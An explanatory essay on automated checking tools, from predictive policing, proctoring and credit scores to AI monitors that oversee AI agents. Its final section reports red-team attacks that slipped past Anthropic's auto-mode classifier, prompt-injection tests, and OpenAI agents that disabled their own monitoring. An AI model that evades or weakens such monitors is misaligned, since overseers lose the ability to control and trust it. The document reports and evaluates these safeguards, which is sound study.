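The Markup didn't publish a comparison of Plainfield's software with simpler methods, so its result doesn't show whether the software predicted crime any better than they would have. For the same shifts, one could choose the same number of boxes in each of three other ways: at random, by counting the past year's crimes, and by asking an analyst. If the software's boxes contained no more crimes than those chosen from the yearly count, the town was paying for predictions it could have made with a spreadsheet.

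A low hit rate can still be a good reason not to buy the software. At a hit rate under 0.5%, an officer would have to visit more than 200 boxes to be in the right place for one crime, and at 0.1%, 1,000 boxes. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year, and a police captain said the money might have been better spent on the town's youth mentoring programme. When police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the predictions, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

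If patrols deter crime, they also lower the hit rate, the share of crimes that fall inside the software's boxes. A force that watches only this rate could therefore mistake successful prevention for bad forecasting. In Southwest, the rate was 4.7% when officers had the analyst's map and 3.9% when they had the software's. The drop may be chance, but it is what we would expect if patrols were deterring thieves.

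### Chicago's list of people

In 2012, Chicago's police started the Strategic Subject List, or "heat list", to try to predict who would be involved in gun violence. It later scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being a "party to violence", which could mean shooting someone or being shot. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to interest the police, according to the R Street Institute.

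Robert McDaniel had little criminal record, but police visited and warned him because the algorithm had flagged him. It's hard to see what could have proved the algorithm wrong about him. If someone on the list is later shot, the prediction was right, and if nothing happens, the police can say the warning worked.

*Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is RAND's evaluation of a 2013 pilot of the list, which then had 426 people on it. The department gave their names to local commanders, who were supposed to take some preventive action. The researchers matched the people on the list with similar people who weren't on it, and also checked whether gun violence had changed across the city.

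Chicago's heat list didn't reduce gun violence. The people on it were as likely to be shot as the comparison group, but more likely to be arrested. The arrests could mean that the list had correctly identified dangerous people, or that officers looking for a suspect had started with the names they'd been given. Before the evaluation came out, *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a post on the blog mathbabe, had criticized the police for citing arrests of listed people as proof of the list's accuracy. If being on the list makes arrest more likely, even a list of randomly chosen people would seem accurate by that measure.

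The evaluation covered an early version, and matching is weaker than random assignment because the groups may differ in ways the records don't show. The failure may also have been due more to what the police did than to whom they chose. "Focused deterrence" programmes also target the people at highest risk, but they combine a warning with an offer of social services. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most such programmes reduced violence.

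### How patrols can confirm their own forecasts

The arrests in Chicago are an example of a feedback loop. A force sends officers to a place, they find offences there, and the new records make the place look even riskier.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published model to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The model would have concentrated patrols in mostly black neighbourhoods. Surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city, so the records largely showed where the police had looked before.

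Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, described the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B. The urn holds 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B. To decide where to send a patrol, the force draws a ball and puts it back. If the patrol finds an incident, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

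Since the districts have equal crime, the next ball added has a 60% chance of being red. On average, the urn will then hold 60.6 red balls out of 101, which is still 60%. The same is true of every later ball, so the expected split stays at 60 to 40. As the force collects more data, it all seems to confirm that A has 50% more crime.

The outcome is worse if the force sends every patrol to the district with the most records. PredPol's rule is closer to this, because it picks only the top 20 boxes. The table shows the expected records under each rule if one patrol in ten finds an incident.

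| Patrols so far | Patrols split according to the records | Every patrol goes to the leading district | Split according to the records, with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 60, B 40 | A 60, B 40 | A 60, B 40 |
| 1,000 | A 120, B 80 (60% in A) | A 160, B 40 (80% in A) | A 84, B 64 (57% in A) |
| 10,000 | A 660, B 440 (60% in A) | A 1,060, B 40 (96% in A) | A 308, B 288 (52% in A) |

The last column uses the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed. The force records each incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. Of the first 1,000 patrols, 600 go to A and find 60 incidents, and 400 go to B and find 40. The force keeps 40% of A's incidents and 60% of B's, which is 24 from each. Both records now grow at the same speed, so the old imbalance slowly fades. Dividing incidents by patrols would show at once that both districts have the same rate,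 one incident for every ten patrols.

These are averages, and a real city gets only one run. If the records had started at 6 and 4 instead of 60 and 40, a few lucky finds early could have changed the split a lot, and later patrols would have preserved the change. About two times in three, A's long-run share would end up between 45% and 75%. But if A has even slightly more crime than B, the uncorrected urn eventually sends almost every patrol to A.

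Both corrections require the force to know where its patrols went. The Markup asked 38 police departments for this information, and only Plainfield provided more than one day's worth.

### How strong the loop is in practice

The urn exaggerates the problem for crimes that victims report. A homeowner will usually call the police about a burglary whether or not a patrol car was in the street, so B's burglaries get into the records without any patrols. PredPol's Los Angeles trial covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The urn fits Oakland's drug offences much better, because the police rarely hear about a drug sale unless they go looking.

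Victims' reports are also biased. Americans reported less than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022, and an earlier federal study found that black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. In 2021 The Markup and the news site Gizmodo found that PredPol's predictions fell disproportionately on poor, black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 cities. Some of that disparity may reflect real differences in crime and some may reflect differences in reporting, but nobody can tell from the predictions alone how much each contributed.

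*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of people arrested on software days and analyst days in the Los Angeles trial. Brantingham and Mohler are the two founders of PredPol, but the random assignment of days makes this a better test than any simulation. A trial in Indianapolis, one of the six in Lee and colleagues' review, also found no disproportionate effect on arrests of minorities.

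The Los Angeles result is good evidence that the software didn't make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. But if the analysts' maps were already biased, the software could have been just as biased and the trial would still have found no difference. The trial also couldn't reveal a slow feedback loop, because the software learned every morning from the records of all days, including those when officers used the analysts' maps. To detect one, researchers would have to keep some districts on each method for years and give each method only its own districts' records.

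### Checking places the software didn't flag

An institution that checks only what its tool has flagged can't learn what the tool missed. Lenders have this problem with the applicants they refuse. The Louisville researchers avoided it by also watching the exam videos that the software had rated low priority. In the urn example, a force that sends every patrol to district A will never find out that B has as much crime, however carefully it checks its results in A.

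The remedy is to send some patrols to places chosen at random and keep their results separate. If the force in the example set aside 5% of its patrols for this and divided them equally, each district would get 25 of the first 1,000. Those patrols would find two or three incidents in each district, far too few to compare. After 10,000 patrols, each district would have had 250 random visits, which would have found about 25 incidents and put its true rate between 6% and 14%. That is precise enough to show that B doesn't have half as much crime as A, but not to detect a difference of a fifth.

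## Why some tools were withdrawn and others stayed

Few police forces ever found out whether crime prediction software prevented any crime, so they seldom dropped it because of measured failure. In the best-known American cases, they dropped it because money ran out, a new chief disliked it or somebody sued. Universities have switched off AI-writing detectors but kept plagiarism checkers from the same company. American mortgage lenders have known about the faults of credit scores for decades but could hardly stop using them.

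### Los Angeles blames the budget

The Los Angeles police ran two data programmes at the same time. PredPol marked boxes on a map for property crime. Operation LASER, which began in 2011, targeted gun and gang violence, and analysts rather than software picked its patrol zones. The department also issued lists of "chronic offenders" whom it thought likely to commit violent crimes.

The department stopped issuing these lists in August 2018, after protests, but the public didn't learn of it until the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). That month the inspector general, who couldn't measure the programmes' effect on crime, reported that officers had used inconsistent criteria to label people. At a meeting in April, the police chief, Michel Moore, credited the programmes with the lowest crime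 rates in years, but members of the civilian commission that oversees the police were sceptical. The next day Moore and other leaders ended LASER, and a spokesman explained that its data was "inconsistent".

The department kept using PredPol after the audit. In October 2019 it promised to consult community groups, report regularly on the people and places it targeted, and create a unit to oversee its data strategies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). The same month the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigned against both programmes, organised a letter from 450 academics rejecting the thinking behind PredPol's algorithm.

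In April 2020 Moore dropped PredPol, effective immediately. In a memo reported by BuzzFeed News, he blamed the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, which had led to a freeze on new contracts. Moore said the software would have cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Hamid Khan of the coalition didn't believe Moore's explanation and credited the campaign.

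The timing favours Moore's account. Six months earlier, with the audit published and the campaign well under way, the department had chosen to reform the programme rather than end it. But a police chief still chooses what to cut under a freeze, and a few hundred thousand dollars is a small sum for a force that size. PredPol was easy to cut because the department still couldn't show after nine years that it reduced crime, and the protests meant that keeping it would have been unpopular.

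### Chicago's grant runs out

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of Chicago's heat list with $3.8 million in federal grants. The police retired the programme on November 1, 2019, a month after the last grant ended. In January 2019 the police still had no plan for running it without federal money, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). In August they still hadn't received the model itself from the researchers.

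The inspector general found several problems with the programme. The police hadn't updated the scores for almost two and a half years before the final version. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a non-violent misdemeanour, got a score, but people who had been shot and never arrested didn't. A district commander guessed that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed only 16% as members.

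Evaluations never caught up with the software either. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department replied that it was already using the fifth. Nobody had evaluated the versions in between. An institution can always answer a bad result this way if its vendor keeps issuing new versions.

In August 2019 the police announced their decision to end the programme, and the inspector general published criticisms of it the following January. The R Street Institute attributes the programme's end to those criticisms, which doesn't fit the dates very well. The inspector general's review was already under way when the police made their announcement, so it may have contributed to the decision, but KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the police planned to stop when the grant ran out.

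The scores remained in police records after the model was switched off. Officers had been writing them into arrest reports since 2015, and the county sheriff had direct access to them. The inspector general told the police to delete the scores from their databases, end outside agencies' access to them, rewrite their orders and inform commanders. Officers kept visiting people thought to be at risk, but chose whom to visit in other ways.

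### Bans and a settlement

Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was based, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020. The ban did not change police practice, because the department had stopped using PredPol's software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. Mills told the Los Angeles Times that prediction could have been useful for solving problems with residents, but officers had used it only for enforcement. KQED reported that he wanted the ban to last until the technology was "peer reviewed and scientifically proven".

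PredPol supported the ban too. The city can readmit such software if it passes new legislation and finds that the technology won't perpetuate bias, and the company said its product already met the ordinance's conditions. Oakland's council voted for a ban in January 2021, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a crude algorithm to list "prolific offenders", some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. The deputies looked for reasons to issue fines, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. One wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". If that was the goal, a more accurate list wouldn't have made the programme acceptable. Wilson (2024) describes the visits in *Case Closed*, written for the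 Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented four residents who sued.

The residents settled in December 2024, just before the trial, for $105,000, paid by a risk fund for Florida's sheriffs. Wilson writes that the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution, but the admission in the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) is narrower. It says that deputies' visits went beyond what any member of the public may do at a stranger's door, and that they interfered with family life. The sheriff denied liability, and the court had already held that the written policies weren't unconstitutional on their face. The sheriff also agreed never to return to a substantially similar programme, and the court can enforce that promise.

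The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that many tools fall outside this ban. Forecasts about places are still legal, so a European force could use maps like PredPol's. A force can also use a tool that scores people if it supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. The European Commission's guidelines require those facts to be real and substantial, so that police can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a score. Scoring tools allowed under this exception count as "high-risk" and must meet other requirements, including human oversight.

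The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement. National governments can also act without relying on the ban. The Dutch probation service had been using a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year when an investigation found that the tool had misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. The Dutch justice ministry then told the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it.

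### What the police use now

A city that cancels its contract protects its own residents, but the vendor can keep selling the product elsewhere. When PredPol became Geolitica, it stopped advertising itself as "The Predictive Policing Company" and adopted the slogan "Data-Driven Community Policing". *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) reports that SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and went on maintaining versions of its algorithms. SoundThinking also took over Geolitica's clients, the R Street Institute reports. SoundThinking's announcement of its 2025 results still lists ResourceRouter, software that directs patrols.

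Prediction has also moved into real-time crime centres, where police staff watch camera feeds and other live data. The R Street Institute notes that vendors now talk about "data fusion" instead of predicting crime. This shift makes evaluation harder, because a centre that combines a dozen sources may have no single forecast to test. In Los Angeles, researchers could compare days when police used one map with days when they used another. Governments are starting new projects too. In August 2025 the British government announced a plan for a map that would use AI to forecast where crime was likely in England and Wales.

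### Universities keep one product and drop another

Besides Vanderbilt, Australian Catholic University and Washington State, the universities that switched off AI-writing detectors between 2023 and 2026 include Yale, Cape Town and Curtin, in Western Australia. Curtin and Washington State both kept Turnitin's text-matching checker.

Turnitin's AI detector was easy to give up because it was part of a product that universities already used. They could turn it off without cancelling the contract or retraining anyone. They also lost little usable evidence, because where a panel won't convict on a score alone, somebody has to find drafts, false references or other proof anyway, and the flag only shows where to look. A text match, by contrast, comes with its source, so the instructor can use it in a hearing.

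None of this shows that these universities now handle AI use better, because they had no reliable count of undetected cases before they switched the detector off and still have none. Commercial detectors have also improved since 2023, so a university that dropped its detector over early error rates might reach a different conclusion about a newer product. It would still have to decide what to do when a high score is the only evidence against a student.

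### Proctoring loses some exams

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign stopped using Proctorio in 2021 after complaints about problems including poor access for disabled students. But sales of proctoring software held up after campuses reopened. *Automated Proctoring Swept In During Pandemic* (Young, 2021) cites an Educause study in which 63% of American and Canadian colleges mentioned remote proctoring on their websites. Some may have meant human proctors, so the share using automated flags was probably lower.

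More than 2,000 people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison signed a petition to ban the software. The university renewed its contract anyway, though a spokesman said the number of instructors using it had "drastically decreased" since the spring. Leaving the choice to instructors avoids conflict, and a university can keep a tool on these terms for years with few users.

Some professional bodies have gone further than the universities. ACCA, an international accountancy body based in London, announced that it would end most remote exams in March 2026 because cheating methods were outpacing its safeguards. The organisation that runs the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, also decided to return most candidates to test centres in 2026. Students had complained mainly about false flags, which mostly harm the candidate, but these bodies were worried about undetected cheating, which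 lowers the value of the qualifications that professional bodies sell.

### One score for lenders, buyers and investors

Since the mid-1990s, American mortgage lenders have used Fair Isaac's scores to approve borrowers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use them when they buy the loans, and investors use them to judge securities backed by those loans. Each group has a reason to use the scores because the others do.

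Suppose a lender makes 1,000 mortgages a year of $300,000 each and earns $4,000 on each one it sells. Switching to a more accurate score from another company would let it find 30 more good borrowers and earn another $120,000. But if loan buyers accept only the old score, a lender that switches can't sell any loans and loses $4 million. Even if buyers accept both scores, investors may pay slightly less for loans with a score they don't know. A 0.1% discount comes to $300 a loan, or $309,000 on 1,030 loans, more than twice what the better score would earn.

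These invented figures show how a tool can become entrenched, meaning that dropping it would cost so much that institutions keep it regardless of its errors. Every lender in the example would gain if they all switched together, but any lender that switched first would lose.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept using versions of Fair Isaac's credit score from around the turn of the century for about two decades, while the company released newer ones. In 2022 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, approved two replacements, one from Fair Isaac and the other, VantageScore 4.0, from a company owned by the three big credit bureaus. In July 2025 the agency's director announced that lenders could use VantageScore for loans they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. VantageScore can score people with shorter credit histories, which may help some of those with little credit on record. Competition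 could weaken Fair Isaac's hold on the market, but lenders would still be refusing borrowers on the basis of a score.

Credit records are also used outside lending. Many American insurers set car and home premiums partly with scores built from credit files, and some employers check applicants' credit reports, though generally without a score. California and Massachusetts don't let car insurers use credit history. Insurers there can still compete because the rule applies to all of them.

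### What the four histories have in common

The table compares the histories, with plagiarism checkers and AI-writing detectors on separate lines because they ended so differently.

| Tool | Who paid for errors | Who could complain | Were outcomes measured? | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Lenders for bad loans, applicants for wrong refusals | Applicants, with legal rights to reasons and corrections | Yes, but only for people who got loans | Nothing; newer scores now compete with the old one |
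| Plagiarism checkers | Mainly students | Students, who could point to the source | Rarely | Nothing |
| AI-writing detectors | Students, and staff who ran hearings | Students, through hearings, appeals and courts | Hardly ever, since nobody knew who had used AI | Other evidence and new kinds of assessment |
| Proctoring software | Mainly students | Students, through petitions and appeals | Rarely | Usually nothing; sometimes human proctors or test centres |
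| Crime prediction | People the police targeted, and taxpayers | Mostly campaigners, since few people knew of a flag | In a few trials | Analysts' maps and other data tools |

Complaints alone don't get a tool withdrawn. Americans sent the CFPB millions of complaints about credit reports in 2025, and lenders still use credit scores. The amount of work a complaint creates for the institution matters more. A credit bureau can settle most disputes easily by exchanging coded messages, but a university has to gather evidence and hold hearings when a student disputes a detector's result. Dropping the detector removed much of that work.

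Differences in measurement don't explain which tools stayed either. Lenders measured the most and kept their tool, but universities also kept plagiarism checkers for twenty years with little idea of their false positive rate. A tool can also stay because it does a modest job well enough, as plagiarism checkers do, so its survival alone isn't evidence of entrenchment.

### Explanations for why tools stay

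Five cases are too few to settle why some tools last. In a larger study, *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. They counted the reasons in each case, and there was often more than one.

| Reason for the cancellation | Systems, out of 61 |
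|---|---|
| The government doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The government was concerned about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

Governments do sometimes drop tools that don't work. But it is easier to doubt that a tool works than to measure its effectiveness, and governments cancelled 31 of the systems after they were already in use. The German state of Baden-Württemberg did better by inviting an independent review during its trial of PRECOBS, a crime-prediction system, and using the results to decide against it.

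Redden and colleagues looked only at systems that governments had stopped, so the counts can't show which pressures work. Governments may have kept just as many systems that attracted protests and bad press. The researchers also found many of their cases through the news, which would make media coverage look more important than it was.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 public and commercial algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place and were still using the other 16, which allows a comparison between the two groups. But the researchers chose well-documented campaigns, so the sample leaves out tools that nobody campaigned against.

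Profit only partly explains which tools stayed. Vendors made money from every tool in the table, including the ones that customers dropped. In lending, the lenders also earn more when the credit score is right. That gives them a good reason to use some score, but it doesn't explain why mortgage lenders stayed with an old version after Fair Isaac had released newer ones.

Institutions' dependence on a tool explains much better whether they withdrew it or kept it. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could abandon a stand-alone chatbot far more easily than an algorithm built into other systems. When a court ruled against Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, officials had to quickly find another way of assessing people. Sharing a tool's output doesn't by itself create this dependence. Chicago's scores had reached the sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office, but they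 could all do their jobs without the scores.

The law has helped keep some tools in use and remove others. American lenders adopted scoring partly because it protected them in court. AI-writing detectors gave universities no such protection once their own panels, and the ombudsman in England, began asking for more than a score. Pasco County's programme ended in a payout. But removing a tool by lawsuit is slow. Johnson and colleagues report that lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, and spent over $40,000 on experts before the state settled a case about home-care budgets.

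Who pays after a lawsuit can also affect whether a tool is withdrawn. Arkansas had to pay three plaintiffs $460,000, while interRAI, which developed the algorithm, paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues argue that vendors should share the liability, because otherwise they can keep selling a harmful tool to other customers.

In these histories, contracts mostly gave institutions a chance to drop a bad tool. Chicago stopped when a grant expired, and Los Angeles stopped during a freeze on new contracts. Neither had to declare the software a failure. Wisconsin passed up its chance and renewed. An automatic review at each renewal would at least force someone to say what the tool had achieved.

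The remaining explanation, the lack of an alternative, fits exam proctoring best. A university can't easily supervise students who live hours away, so it may keep software whose flags it rarely checks. Police forces could go back to their analysts' maps, which often marked the same places as the software. To give up automated tools, mortgage lenders would have to hire and train people to judge borrowers, and persuade loan buyers to trust those people's judgment.

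Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to plan and budget for a back-up in advance. Sometimes the alternative is simply more work for staff. Young reports that chemistry lecturers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gave up Respondus's software because it wouldn't run on many students' laptops. Instead, they split the class into four groups that got the questions in different orders, and checked a homework-help website for posted questions after every exam. They still found a few cheats, often by checking which student had a question on screen when it was posted.

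## Where AI systems already monitor other AI systems

The Maryland chemistry lecturers gave up their proctoring software and did the checking themselves. Companies that use AI agents have instead been handing checking over to AI, because the agents do far more than people can follow. Anthropic has built an AI monitor into the programming agent it sells, and OpenAI runs monitors over the agents its own staff use. Neither system is much more than a year old, and most of the evidence about them comes from the companies that built them.

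### Replacing the "approve" button

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on the user's computer, so a bad command can delete work or publish something private. By default it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests, though even careful users would approve nearly everything if nearly every command was harmless. About 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

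Users refused more often when asked to approve more at once, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude showed them for a whole task. Some probably just wanted something different, but a plan is also easier to judge than a command that comes after dozens of others.

Auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026, hands approval of an agent's actions to an AI monitor called a classifier. Actions that only read files aren't checked, nor are edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those later. The classifier checks all other actions against more than twenty rules, such as one against mass-deleting stored data, and decides whether the user authorised them. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway it.

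When the classifier blocks something, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. A wrong flag therefore usually leads to one retry, whereas the nursing student at Australian Catholic University waited six months for the university to clear her. At the 0.4% false positive rate Anthropic measured, an agent that sends 500 harmless commands to the classifier overnight will have about two of them wrongly blocked.

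On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change, whereas Turnitin had given universities less than a day.

### The evidence for the switch

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment while Claude Code asked for their approval as usual. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

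The testers also got worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reported how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
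| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had kept both checks and run a command only when the person and the classifier both allowed it, it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. Requiring a person to approve every command would therefore have added a lot of work and very little safety. If the two made their mistakes independently, the classifier should have missed about 16 of the 143 commands that testers caught (11% of 143). It missed six, so the testers mostly caught commands that were also easy for the classifier to detect.

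The testers were working on somebody else's project, and a developer might look harder at a command that could wipe out their own. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and Anthropic was testing a product it sells. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that these problems probably don't explain all of it. We can't tell from the experiment how the classifier compares with someone who reads every request properly. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who do that.

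The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Its 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped during Anthropic employees' work. It missed only about nine, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that came to light afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The false positive rate is more precise because it comes from 10,000 real commands, but these were all from Anthropic employees, and customers may work differently.

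Anthropic also compared customers' sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic advises them to manually review actions that change important live systems. If users follow that advice, the riskiest work will go through manual approval, and those sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the two checks are equally good.

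Two outside companies also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic artificial attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting. Apollo then tried attacks that were new to Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately hard, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

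Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the models were resisting nearly all the attacks without the classifier. The result for OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, is better evidence that a second model helps. Its automatic reviewer cut the success rate of attacks from 19% to about 6%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

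### What customers still check by hand

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that adopted auto mode, mostly to save time. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they are better evidence of why customers wanted it than of how well it worked. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started building a substitute that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person, but dropped the project when auto mode came out. One of Zhou's agents has since worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. with nobody watching and left three proposed changes for a person to review in the morning.

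The three engineers who describe their limits each restrict automatic approval in some situations. Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto, a business-software company, checks every action by hand when working on live systems.

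This is a more realistic use of people's attention than in university proctoring, where instructors were supposed to review every flag and mostly didn't. These engineers save their effort for work in which a mistake would have serious consequences. That depends on each engineer recognising such work in advance, and nobody has measured how well they do it.

At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false positives alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless commands has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to determine how many should have been blocked.

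### OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's agents can access some of the company's internal systems, including the code of its safeguards. The company's monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and classifies anything suspicious by category and severity. In March 2026 the company said it had checked tens of millions of sessions in five months, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed those alerts. No session outside testing reached the highest severity level, which is meant for conduct such as sustained scheming.

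People can manage 1,000 alerts over five months, since reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. The California bar exam's software, by contrast, flagged more than a third of the candidates. But a monitor that raises so few alerts could also be missing a lot, and OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure the monitor's false negative rate on real work. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so it doesn't show how much misconduct both they and the monitor missed.

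OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company suspended staff access to a model built for very long tasks after it behaved in ways that the usual tests hadn't revealed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session as it unfolds and can pause it to ask the user whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the misses to be minor. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so new kinds of misconduct would be a harder test.

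The person who decides after a pause also wants the task finished, which is a reason to expect some people to approve it without checking carefully. However, a rare pause may get more attention than Claude Code's constant requests did.

By October the system had several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order. The first is a set of activation probes, small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic, where it can look for misconduct the monitors didn't flag.

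*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week test of the monitoring system, as it stood on July 21, found gaps in it. Rein works at METR and Kaufman at Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and they had access to OpenAI's code and staff. The public account of the test is much shorter than the 61-page report OpenAI received. Few buyers of the older tools saw an outside test this thorough, and fewer still saw one before a serious public failure.

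OpenAI has also started to publish its failures. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. In October the company disclosed that two agents had weakened its monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began letting four outside organisations assess its models and monitors on site in November, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Such rules would have been useful in the Los Angeles policing trial, where most of the researchers had a financial stake in the software. But the reporting framework is voluntary, unlike the adverse action notices that lenders have to send.

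OpenAI combines monitors with other measures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists isolated environments, which keep a model away from outside systems, and safeguards that block actions. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds fixed tests and audits that try to bring out bad behaviour.

### Why companies use more than one check

A hypothetical example shows why monitoring is layered. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions, and 100 of them contain serious misconduct. Its monitor catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other sessions. That is about 10,000 wrong flags, or 111 for every correct one, because serious misconduct is so rare. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to review them all.

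The company therefore adds a second check that looks only at the flagged sessions. It passes on 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, about 86 bad sessions and 100 harmless ones reach a person. Reviewing them takes less than 16 hours, and nearly half of those flags are correct.

| Stage | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Time to review them all |
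|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 9,999,900 | about 833,000 hours |
| After the first check | 90 | about 10,000 | about 840 hours |
| After the second check, independent errors | about 86 | about 100 | about 16 hours |
| After the second check, some shared errors | about 86 | about 1,880 | about 164 hours |

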